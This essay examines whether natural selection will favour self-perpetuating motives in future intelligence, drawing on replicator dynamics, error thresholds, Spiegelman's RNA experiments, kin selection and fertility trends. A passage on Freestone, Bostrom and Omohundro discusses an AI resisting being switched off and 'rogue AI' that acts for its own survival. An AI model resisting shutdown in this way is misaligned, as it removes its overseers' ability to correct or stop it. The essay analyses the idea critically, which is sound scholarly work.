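# Does persistence require self-perpetuating motives? The selection argument and the future of intelligence

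## What is the selection argument about motivation and survival?

The selection argument is a claim about which motivations will exist in the long run. It extends Charles Darwin's logic of natural selection from plants and animals to anything that acts on motives and either reproduces or keeps itself going. This includes animals, people, and any artificial agents that could copy or maintain themselves. Its conclusion is that entities whose motivations favour their own continuation will replace those whose motivations do not, and that the intelligence of the far future will therefore be self-perpetuating.

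A motivation, for this purpose, is whatever in an entity makes it choose actions that it expects to bring about a certain result. The argument then runs:

1. Entities differ in what they are motivated to do.
2. They pass their motivations on, to offspring, to copies or to later versions of themselves.
3. What an entity is motivated to do affects how well it continues or spreads.
4. The resources that all of them need are limited.
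5. Therefore motivations that favour self-perpetuation come to dominate.

The first three premises are the textbook conditions for natural selection, with "motivation" in place of "trait". The premise about resources has a different origin, and the argument's claim about replacement depends almost entirely on it.

### Lewontin's conditions, fitness, replicators and vehicles

The short statement of natural selection that biologists and philosophers cite most often is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Second, different forms survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable. The population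 evolves as long as all three hold. The scheme can be applied to motives only because Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, which means that traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes.

The heredity condition should require the trait to be heritable, not fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a generation in which tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. In the next generation, height makes no difference to reproduction, but the population has still become taller. For the selection argument, this means the motive itself has to carry over. If a motive helps an entity leave many successors but they lack that motive, it does not spread. Inheritance can be loose, since Godfrey-Smith's account requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked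 at random from the two generations. How much must carry over for a later thing to count as the same pattern is a separate question.

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type increases its numbers or influence in a given environment. Counting offspring per head can miss differences in this rate. Godfrey-Smith uses the example of two kinds of cell that each split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every cell leaves exactly two offspring, but the first kind doubles each day while the second multiplies by about 1.41, the square root of two. After ten days, one cell of the first kind has become 1,024 cells and one of the second kind has become 32.

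Whether a trait helps its owner spread can depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. When the tube contained a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, a motive that helps its owner spread in one setting could give no advantage in another.

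"Self-perpetuation" could mean perpetuating a replicator or a vehicle, two terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces to the biologist Richard Dawkins. A replicator is something whose structure gets copied, such as a gene. A vehicle is the body or system that carries replicators and acts in the world, such as an organism. The philosopher David Hull preferred the term "interactor" for whatever interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some replicators multiply more than others. Motives belong to vehicles, but replicators are what last for thousands of generations. A Pacific salmon that dies after spawning has perpetuated its genes very successfully, but not its body. Anyone who predicts that the future belongs to self-perpetuating motives should say whether those motives aim to perpetuate the vehicle or the replicator.

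### The replicator equation and a worked example

The mathematics behind "come to dominate" is short. The replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use more than any other, tracks each type's share of a population over time:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in type i, fᵢ is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by share. A type's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the type's fitness and the average, so types with above-average fitness gain share and types with below-average fitness lose it.

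Suppose a population of 1,000 in which type A has 990 members and grows 3% per generation, while type B has 10 members and grows 5%. The average growth rate is initially 3.02%, so B's share rises by only about 0.02 of a percentage point per generation. But the ratio of B to A is multiplied by 1.05/1.03, or about 1.019, every generation. Going from 1:99 to 1:1 requires a 99-fold increase, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239 generations. By then, B's share is rising by about half a percentage point per generation. After another 239 generations, B makes up 99% of the population.

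| Generation | A's share | A's number, no limit | B's number, no limit | A's number, total capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 990 | 10 | 990 |
| 239 | 50% | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 500 |
| 478 | 1% | 1.35 billion | 134 billion | 10 |
| 598 | 0.1% | 47 billion | 47 trillion | 1 |

Without a limit on the total population, type A never shrinks. At generation 478 it has 1.35 billion members, well over a million times as many as it started with, and it has "lost" only in the sense that the other type has 99 times as many. If the members of A were contented minds with no interest in their own propagation, there would be more contented minds than ever. If the total is capped and the necessary deaths fall on both types alike, A is down to a single member by about generation 598, and one chance death would then eliminate it.

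Lewontin made the same observation about bacteria. Two strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if they divide at different speeds, so the principle does not require competition for scarce resources. A fuller axiomatic version, which he credits to Williams, adds a limit on population size. *Alternate Models of Replicator Dynamics* (Wesson and Rand, 2013) describes the replicator equation as starting from exponential growth, then subtracting average fitness to hold the total constant and model competition between strategies. Yet the same equation also describes shares in a population that grows forever. A prediction stated only in shares is therefore compatible with either half of the table, and self-perpetuators could come to make up nearly the whole population without anyone else disappearing.

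Scarcity alone also doesn't guarantee that a type that does worse in encounters with a rival will die out. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) starts from equations that ecologists use for absolute numbers. These include each type's intrinsic growth rate (its rate when rare and left alone) and its gains and losses from meeting other types. Tarnita and Traulsen show that a replicator equation built only from the encounters gives the right outcome if the intrinsic rates are equal or the population grows without bound, but can fail if the population is bounded and the rates are unequal. In one of their predator-prey cases, the prey dies out when both types have an intrinsic rate of 1. If the prey's rate is 1.5 and the encounters are unchanged, both types persist indefinitely, with the prey settling at about 18% of the total.

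Crowding can also change which qualities selection favours. In the usual models, individuals that do well breed faster. In *Density games*, Novak and colleagues (2013) instead modelled populations in which doing well makes an individual less vulnerable to crowding. Selection may then favour types that need less food and energy. "Motivations that favour self-perpetuation" therefore need not mean an urge to multiply as fast as possible, which could be a handicap in a crowded world.

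### Three claims of different strength

The conclusion of the argument contains an ambiguity. A motivation can "favour" self-perpetuation by aiming at it, or merely by having it as a result. Add the circular reading that critics of Darwin have always pounced on, and there are three claims that people can have in mind:

- The tautology: what persists is what persists.
- The behavioural claim: types that behave in self-perpetuating ways come to dominate.
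- The motive claim: those types must have self-perpetuation as their highest motive.

The writer Jamie Freestone states the motive claim most plainly in his essay *There is only one goal or drive*. It begins with the familiar worry that an AI that manages someone's schedule might resist being switched off, because a deleted AI can't manage a schedule. Nick Bostrom, drawing on Stephen Omohundro, treats managing the schedule as the AI's final goal, pursued for its own sake, and self-preservation as an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps achieve the final one. Freestone thinks this is the wrong way round. He argues that self-perpetuation is the final goal of living things and everything else they do is instrumental to it, and he can't see why AI would be different.

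Freestone's example is a bacterium, *Aliivibrio fischeri*, that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each cell secretes a signalling molecule and carries a detector protein that responds only to a high concentration of it. In open water the signal drifts away. Inside the squid, where the cells are packed together, it builds up, activates the detector and switches on the genes for light. The glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the bacteria get sugar. Freestone argues that the glow exists because it kept the bacteria fed and their genes copied, so it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of glowing.

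That is a good account of why the glow exists, but it isn't evidence about what a bacterium wants. Freestone would agree, since he denies that bacteria have conscious or deliberate goals. He extends the argument to AI through the general principle that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. He freely admits that this principle is "tautological" but says "it's hard to deny."

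He has one argument that goes beyond the tautology. He reasons that self-perpetuation can exist without any other goal, but no other goal can exist without self-perpetuation, because whatever pursues it won't last long enough. He concludes that self-perpetuation has priority and is the final goal if anything is. But a precondition for every goal needn't be the purpose of those goals. A mountaineer needs oxygen for every step of the climb but doesn't climb in order to breathe. The precondition is also weaker than it looks, since an agent has to last only as long as its project does, and someone else may maintain it, as people do with paintings that survive for centuries.

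Freestone weakens the claim further in his footnotes. He holds that all goals are to some extent illusory, and that even an AI competent at keeping itself going "still won't have a goal in the metaphysical sense"; conditions will have filtered out the AIs that behaved otherwise. On this account, "final goal" describes a pattern among the survivors, not something inside an agent that steers its choices. This is the behavioural claim, and his practical conclusion requires nothing stronger. He expects rogue AI only where an AI's work contributes to its own survival and reproduction.

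In a comment on the essay, one reader pointed out that plenty of people want sex without offspring, so an intelligence can evidently pursue something other than reproduction. Similarly, an AI might want to satisfy its developers, who would then give it more computing power and upgrade it, even if it had no desire for the upgrade. Freestone replied that he was still unsure how future AIs would reproduce, and that if enough people separated sex from reproduction, humans would start to disappear. That may be true, but it concerns populations that stop reproducing, whereas the AI in the reader's example keeps getting upgraded while caring about something else. The example is therefore a problem for the claim about motives, but not for the claim about behaviour.

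### The charge of tautology, and what the standard reply rescues

Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and critics have called the phrase empty for nearly as long. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the principle amounts to "those that leave more offspring leave more offspring". Biologists have invited this criticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes. In 1968, for example, C. H. Waddington defined the fittest individuals as those most effective at leaving gametes to the next generation. The selection argument can become empty in the same way. If "self-perpetuating motives" means whatever motives the survivors turn out to have, no possible future could count against the argument.

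The standard reply is that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and an organism can have a high propensity to leave offspring but, through bad luck, leave none. On the simplest version, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. Fitness then makes an outcome probable, not certain, and someone can estimate the fitness first and check the outcome afterwards. For example, an experimenter can time how fast each RNA strand doubles in its own tube, with and without the chemical. The doubling times predict that in a mixture the resistant strand should take over when the chemical is present and gain nothing when it is absent, and running the mixture could show that prediction to be wrong.

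The simplest version is too simple, as it happens. Suppose one line of organisms leaves two offspring every year while another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two. But over each two-year stretch the steady line multiplies by four and the erratic one by three. To handle such cases the philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey defined fitness by the long-run growth of all the lineages an individual might found, weighted by their probabilities. On their definition an organism certain to leave one offspring is fitter than one with even chances of none or two, because the gambler's line will almost surely die out eventually. (If every possible line is bound to die out in the end, the measure comes to zero, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply it to the very far future.)

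We also need to measure the disposition without relying on the result it is meant to predict. Suppose past counts put two types at 7 to 3 and the next generation comes out 5 to 5. The estimate may have been wrong, or chance may have intervened. Older counts can't settle which, since chance could have shaped those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours looking at how an organism's traits equip it for its surroundings, independently of the counts. Philosophers still disagree about the details. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, argues that the disposition view withstands all the objections if fitness means an ability, grounded in heritable physical traits, to survive and reproduce in a particular environment over a stated number of generations. That seems about the right standard for the selection argument. Its proponents should name the environment and time span,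 and predict which motives will do well before counting.

By that standard, the behavioural claim is a real hypothesis. For example, it might predict that agents that keep reserves will outlast agents that spend everything in a place with frequent famines, and that prediction could be wrong. The tautology remains true but empty. The reply doesn't support the motive claim, because a disposition to leave successors concerns likely results, and agents with very different motives can share it. One agent might keep reserves because it wants to last, while another keeps the same reserves because it wants to finish a building that will take a thousand years. If their fitness is equal, the ratio between them stays constant under the replicator equation.

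Getting from the behavioural claim to the motive claim therefore requires a further premise, that agents who want something else will sooner or later act less effectively for their own continuation than agents who want continuation above all. The difference could be small. If type B in the example grew 3.02% per generation against A's 3%, it would still draw level after about 23,700 generations. But the difference in growth would have to be real and continue to favour the same type as the environment changed.

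## What has to stay the same for a pattern to persist?

Whether something has persisted depends on which of its features had to carry over. Dinosaurs have persisted if descent is what counts, since billions of living birds descend from them, but not if they had to keep the body plan of *Tyrannosaurus*, which disappeared long ago. The individual animals lived a few decades at most, but some of their genes probably survive in chickens with few changes.

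"Self-perpetuation" is ambiguous. An entity might continue as a particular individual, a gene sequence, a body plan, a set of values or a lineage (a chain of ancestors and descendants that may change greatly over time). It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A couple whose grandchildren all reject their religion have passed on their genes but not their values, while a monastery that recruits from outside can preserve its values for centuries without its members passing on their genes. An entity's essential pattern is the set of features that a later thing must share to count as its continuation. The selection argument makes no definite prediction until someone specifies those features.

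Whether a child counts as a copy of its parent depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. No parent and child are identical if the description is fine enough, and nearly every child is a copy if it is coarse enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) treats this as a general problem in evolutionary theory. Without a principled way to choose the level of detail, the claim that evolution depends on copying becomes arbitrary.

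### Dawkins's replicators and Godfrey-Smith's objection

For Dawkins, the gene is what persists. He says a successful replicator lasts a long time (longevity), produces many copies (fecundity) and is copied accurately (copying fidelity). Longevity here mainly means that the sequence lasts. Any single DNA molecule is short-lived, and when a cell copies a gene and divides, each daughter cell gets only half of the original material.

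Sexual reproduction limits how long a DNA sequence can be and still last. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments, and a long stretch of DNA is more likely to be broken up than a short one. An organism's whole combination of genes lasts only one generation, because sexual reproduction breaks it up. Dawkins argues that even asexual organisms aren't replicators, because they generally can't pass on changes to their bodies. For example, some whiptail lizards reproduce without males, but one that loses a toe still has offspring with all their toes. On this view, only a stretch of genetic information lasts, and it leaves out almost everything people would want to preserve about themselves.

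Natural selection may need only a loose resemblance between parents and offspring. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) argues that selection doesn't require replicates, even under a modest definition: Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way responsible for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does the work, but a child's thumb isn't a replicate of a parent's, because the parent's thumb didn't cause the similarity.

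The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two asexual parents, one of size 0.75 and one of size 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. The larger has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Inheritance is weak, since the parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring differ on average by only 0.05. Yet average size rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring, because the larger parent left more offspring. In a second version, the larger parent's offspring measure 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25, so their average size equals the parent's even though no individual offspring is that size.

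Values pass between people somewhat as songs pass between birds, which is Godfrey-Smith's simplest real case of this kind of transmission. A young bird hears a song, the song leaves a structure in its brain, and years later the bird turns that structure back into sound, which the next generation hears. With more steps and more outside influences, it gets harder to identify any one thing that was copied, though differences are still passed on. Godfrey-Smith accepts that culture has some replicators, but suspects they may be confined to "unimportant phenomena involving photocopiers".

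Defenders of replicators can reply that loose inheritance mixes selection with something like mutation, and that exact copying isolates the effect of selection. That seems fair, and selection can act on motives under either description. But loose inheritance preserves very little for long. If offspring keep a fifth of a parent's difference from the average, as in the first example, grandchildren keep a twenty-fifth and great-grandchildren less than a hundredth. Selection can keep favouring a trait in each generation without preserving any particular ancestor's version of it.

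### The error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much detail selection can preserve when copying is imperfect. The simple version of his answer below follows Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*.

Take a favoured sequence of L units, and suppose that each unit has probability q of being copied correctly. The chance of a perfect copy of the whole sequence is then q multiplied by itself L times, or q^L. Let the favoured sequence produce s copies in the time a mutant produces one. All mutants are equally fit, none mutates back into the favoured sequence, and the total population is constant. If x is the favoured sequence's share, then:

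dx/dt = x (s·q^L − φ), where φ = s·x + (1 − x)

This is the replicator equation with one change: the favoured sequence gets credit only for its perfect copies. The term φ is the average rate of copying. When the favoured sequence is very rare, nearly everything in the population is a mutant and φ is close to 1. So the sequence can recover from rarity only if

s·q^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives L < ln s / (−ln q). For q = 0.999 and s = 10, the limit is 2.3026 / 0.0010005, or about 2,301 units. Below that length, the favoured sequence's share settles at (s·q^L − 1)/(s − 1).

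| Length | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect copies per mutant copy (s·q^L) | Final share of the favoured sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.0 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 2,500 | 8% | 0.8 | 0% |

The favoured sequence becomes a minority well before it disappears, even though it multiplies ten times as fast as its rivals. Raising this advantage, s, from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, to about 4,600, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it to about 23,000. This length limit was a serious puzzle for theories about the origin of life. With an error rate of 1%, which *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls optimistic for the earliest molecules, the limit is about 100 units, enough to encode a protein of only 33 amino acids.

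A population that crosses the threshold, which is called an "error catastrophe", need not die out. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) models two types, a faster breeder with three offspring per parent and a slower one with two. The faster breeder is twice as vulnerable to mutation. When it loses half its offspring to mutation and the slower breeder loses a quarter, both are left with 1.5 unmutated offspring per parent. If the mutation rate rises slightly further, the slower breeder takes over, but the population still grows by almost half each generation.

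Tejero and colleagues argue that selection causes this takeover because it has begun to favour a type that breeds more slowly but suffers less from errors. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The common description, that mutation has overpowered selection, is therefore misleading.

The limit also depends on what counts as the same pattern. If only the sequence's function has to survive, some copying errors do no harm. A formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* adjusts the limit for the proportion of harmless changes. Even if half of all changes are harmless, the limit in the example rises only from 2,301 to about 4,600. It disappears only if every change is harmless, which would mean that the function doesn't depend on the sequence at all.

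### Spiegelman's RNA

A test-tube experiment shows how much a lineage can discard when its circumstances change. Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its RNA genes include instructions for its protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

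They put the RNA in a tube with the purified enzyme and raw materials, and let copying run for 20 minutes at 35°C. Then they moved a small sample to a fresh tube and started again, for 75 reactions in all. They cut the copying time to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, so that the strands completed first had the best chance of getting into the next tube. The strands could lose any part that the enzyme didn't need to recognise them.

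After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, none of the new RNA was the original size. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. The tube was now making RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because the molecules were so much shorter, new ones were appearing 15 times as fast. The molecule's chemical composition had also changed, so it was not just a shortened original. Being short was not enough to be copied this well, because random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process.

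Retellings often exaggerate the loss. *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, says the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218 in 74 generations, a loss of 95%. The 218-unit molecule probably comes from later experiments, and 74 is the number of transfers, not generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so it had to double between three and four times in every tube to make up for the dilution.

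Did the original RNA perpetuate itself? The answer depends on the essential pattern:

| What had to persist | What happened |
|---|---|
| The original molecules | Repeated dilution removed practically all of them |
| The full sequence | Gone by the ninth transfer |
| The ability to make a virus | Gone after the fourth transfer |
| The features that the enzyme recognises | Kept to the end |
| The lineage | Unbroken, and multiplying 15 times as fast |

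The lineage kept only what its new surroundings still required. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes, including the one for the virus's part of the copying enzyme. Losing that gene would normally be fatal to the virus in a bacterium, but the experimenters supplied the enzyme in the tube, so the RNA that replicated best there didn't need the gene.

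Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applies this result to people. He argues that storytelling, friendship and separate minds have lasted because the constraints of human life kept them useful. As technology removes those constraints one by one, he argues, people who keep these traits will lose to people who have dropped them, just as the full-length RNA lost to the short strands.

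The comparison is a good warning, but Mills and colleagues deliberately selected for speed, with an unlimited supply of enzyme and fresh materials. Other conditions favour other molecules, such as the chemical-resistant strand in Lewontin's example. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, Spiegelman drew almost the opposite lesson from the work as a whole. He thought it showed how selection could have pushed molecules towards greater length and complexity before there were any cells. Whether Sotala's extras survive would therefore depend on what future competition favours, which we can't infer from the RNA experiments.

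### Lasting without reproducing

The selection argument also covers entities that simply keep themselves going. Dawkins observed that "survival of the fittest" is a special case of a general law, the survival of the stable. Things that last longer will make up a growing share of what remains, even if nothing reproduces. The biologist Leigh Van Valen, and later the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist Ford Doolittle, argued that this sorting can be real natural selection. Doolittle calls it selection by survival.

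Bouchard's best-known example is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah that is genetically a single tree. It covers more than 100 acres and is probably at least 9,000 years old. Pando grows by sending up new stems from its roots, which leaves less room for competitors to seed. Its size also helps it survive grazing by deer and moose. Doolittle imagines a fixed number of things that never reproduce and die only by chance, but can acquire features that protect them. Those that happen to last have more time to acquire such features, which make them last even longer. He has used this idea to ask whether life on Earth as a whole could be adapted for survival.

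One objection is that nothing replaces what is destroyed. Suppose there are 1,000 hard rocks and 1,000 soft ones, and every thousand years erosion destroys 1% of the hard rocks and 2% of the soft. After 100,000 years, about 366 hard rocks and 133 soft ones remain, so 73% are hard. After 500,000 years, more than 99% are hard, but only about seven are left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a population that only persists tends towards zero. A useful feature also stays with the individual that acquired it. Pando can't pass its advantages to other groves, so every new improvement has to arise in Pando itself.

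Reproduction without inheritance can maintain a population, but it limits what selection can do. Suppose every parent is equally likely to produce either of two types, and one type lives twice as long as the other. The longer-lived type will settle at two-thirds of the population. Selection has increased its share, but the selection argument predicts that self-perpetuators "come to dominate", and for that they need to pass on the trait that helped them.

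Bourrat, in *From Survivors to Replicators*, makes the best case for counting such sorting as natural selection. In his computer models, selection acts on populations without reproduction or heredity, and both can evolve once mutations introduce new variation. On that account, evolution produces the replicators that Dawkins treated as its starting point. I doubt it matters much whether we call the sorting natural selection.

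More important for the selection argument, pure survivors become a shrinking share of the population once something around them can multiply. An entity that never dies and never reproduces has a growth rate of zero, so any type with a positive growth rate will eventually outnumber it.

### Keeping one's form or leaving successors

Even Pando lasts by replacing its parts, since individual stems die and new ones grow from the roots. Lineages replace their design as well. This creates a dilemma for anything motivated to perpetuate itself, because preserving its form and leaving successors can require opposite actions. The Qβ RNA would have faced this dilemma if it had had motives and could control its own copying. If it wanted to remain a virus, it would have rejected every shortened copy, and a competitor that accepted them would have crowded it out. If it wanted only to have descendants, it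 would have accepted the shortened copies, and its descendants would have lost nearly everything that made it a virus.

When conditions are stable and a design already works well, accurate copying serves both aims, and the error threshold shows that a complex design can't last without it. The two aims conflict when conditions change, or when copying is too inaccurate to maintain the design. An agent that could choose its successors would then have to decide how closely they should resemble it.

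Anyone defending the selection argument must make a similar choice about what self-perpetuation means. If it means preserving a detailed form, selection often works against it, and the RNA is a counterexample. If it means leaving descendants of any kind, the argument is easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about what the descendants will be like or whether they will share any of their ancestors' aims. Switching between the two meanings after the fact would allow a defender to count every outcome as support for the argument.

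A desire to leave descendants could be the part that lasts, as the features the enzyme recognised did in the tube. But that depends on the desire still helping to produce copies. If something else in the environment reliably does the copying, a lineage can lose the desire and keep multiplying, just as the RNA did after losing the gene for its copying enzyme.

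## Do living things persist because they want to?

Most living things persist without having any desires. A motive, in the sense used here, involves expecting an action to bring about a result. Bacteria have no such expectations, yet they have been dividing for more than three billion years. *E. coli*, for example, finds food by swimming in a straight line for a second or so, tumbling, and setting off in a random new direction. When the sugar concentration around it is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it. This requires some receptors and a chemical memory of a few seconds, but no concept of food or descendants.

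Plants also persist without motives. A shoot bends towards a window because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen faster. If we say that the shoot "wants" light, we are only describing what it does, and the claim about motives becomes the weaker claim about behaviour. The motive claim is therefore false for most organisms. Animals with brains are a harder test because they do have motives.

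### Why animals want food and sex instead of descendants

A single wish to spread its genes would give a fox little guidance, though it might seem a neater design than separate drives for food, safety, sex and the care of cubs. How many descendants a fox has depends on events long after each choice, often after its own death, so it could hardly learn from the results. It would have to work out how eating this rabbit will affect grandchildren it may never meet. An empty stomach is a signal it can act on now, and foxes that acted on it left more cubs. Hunger is a proxy because the fox pursues food for its own sake, and doing so tended to lead to reproduction in the conditions in which foxes evolved.

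In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that organisms execute adaptations that selection built in the past. Selection couldn't respond to conditions that didn't yet exist, so present conditions can't explain how those adaptations are designed. An animal's behaviour still helps it reproduce only to the extent that its surroundings resemble its ancestors' in the ways that matter to the design.

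Tooby and Cosmides think people miss this because they confuse two processes. Selection looks a little like goal-seeking, since success and failure gradually shape a design. Some animal brains do seek goals, by acting until the world matches a state they represent internally. People who confuse the two can then conclude that the "goal" of evolution must also be the animal's goal.

Other biologists have been more willing to describe animals as pursuing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species follows from one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring raised to maturity. A good argument for this view compares animals to chess programs. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to describe it as trying to win. Perhaps hunger and lust are likewise the instructions by which animals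 try to maximise their fitness.

We can test this by changing the environment. A chess program in an unfamiliar position looks for new winning moves. A hedgehog on a road, however, still rolls into a ball, which protects it against many predators but not against cars. The essay *Adaptation executors* makes the same point about human taste, which evolved when calories were scarce. People whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if taste tracked fitness.

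This matters for the selection argument because a proxy such as hunger can work just as well as a desire for descendants while the environment stays the same. Selection then doesn't favor replacing the proxy with the desire. A direct desire would have an advantage only if the proxy stopped working and the animal could figure out what to do instead.

### When selection favours giving up one's own survival

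Selection doesn't always favour a drive to stay alive. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, starts with parents, who may leave more adult offspring by spending food and effort on the young they already have than by using that food and effort to survive and breed again. If so, a gene that disposes parents to make this sacrifice leaves more copies than a gene that doesn't.

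Hamilton's sequel, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, notes that breeding once and then dying is common, especially among organisms with annual life cycles. This can leave more descendants than surviving to breed again. If a perennial plant leaves three seedlings that survive to flower next year, and has an 80% chance of surviving itself, its line multiplies by 3.8 a year. An annual that puts all its reserves into seed and leaves four surviving seedlings multiplies its line by 4, even though every parent dies. The annual's line grows faster because the extra seedling adds more to it than an 80% chance of the parent surviving would.

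Sterile workers are a stranger case, and they troubled Darwin. Ants, bees and wasps with workers range from species in which workers and queens can switch roles to species whose workers are permanently sterile. A sterile worker has no descendants, so it's hard to see how selection could favour anything it does.

Hamilton had given the answer a year earlier. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) argues that whether a gene spreads depends on whether the behaviour it causes benefits the gene, which may differ from whether it benefits the animal. Relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene can spread by making its carrier help them. Selection favours the help when

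rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness, which is the expected fraction of the recipient's genes that are identical to the helper's through common descent. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If b is 3 and c is 1, then rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so selection favours helping.

Counting copies of a rare gene for helping gives the same answer. The helper gives up one offspring, which would have had a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so the expected loss is 0.5 copies. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, each of its three extra offspring has a 1/2 chance of inheriting it. The expected gain is 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.75 copies, so the net gain is 0.25 copies.

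| Recipient | Relatedness (r) | rb when b = 3 | Favoured when c = 1? | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |
| Unrelated animal | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is enough |

The mathematician Martin Nowak and colleagues argued that relatedness doesn't drive the evolution of sterile workers. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested this by extending Nowak's own model. In the original, offspring are always genetically identical to their mother and have some probability of staying to help her rather than leaving to breed. Liao and colleagues moved some offspring to random nests before they either stayed to help or left to breed. When all the offspring were in random nests, relatedness was zero,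 and sterility didn't evolve even if helpers raised a queen's birth rate a thousandfold.

In a model where the queen's genes determined whether her offspring stayed, sterility evolved much more easily. Queens were under stronger selection to turn offspring into workers when the offspring were less related to them. A worker's sterility may therefore serve the queen's genes at the expense of the worker's own.

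Hamilton's rule needs extra terms when the benefits of help don't simply add up. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) sets out these terms for interactions of any shape. A statistical version of the rule holds for every case of natural selection, even between unrelated individuals, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that such an abstract rule leaves room to dispute what, if anything, it explains. As with fitness, the remedy is to measure the relatedness, costs and benefits before predicting who will help.

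Altruism toward relatives can evolve without any knowledge of genes or relatedness. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved simulated groups of foraging robots that had no family feeling. How altruistic the robots became depended on how closely related they were and on how much helping lowered the helper's fitness and raised the recipient's. Real animals can rely on crude rules, such as feeding whatever begs in their nest. A reed warbler that follows this rule usually feeds its own young, but it will also exhaust itself feeding a cuckoo chick.

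Hamilton wrote that selection should produce organisms that each *appear* to be trying to maximise their "inclusive fitness", which counts their own reproduction and their effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. An organism can appear to be trying to do this without having that aim. A defender of the selection argument can reasonably say that a sterile worker perpetuates its genes, but this makes the genes self-perpetuating rather than the worker. Genes have no motives, and the worker's motives, if it has any, are about larvae and intruders.

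### Human fertility as the hard case

People are the only species that knows sex causes pregnancy, and many use this knowledge to have fewer children. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, up from 8.2 billion in 2024.

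More recent estimates are lower. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. They expect the population to peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

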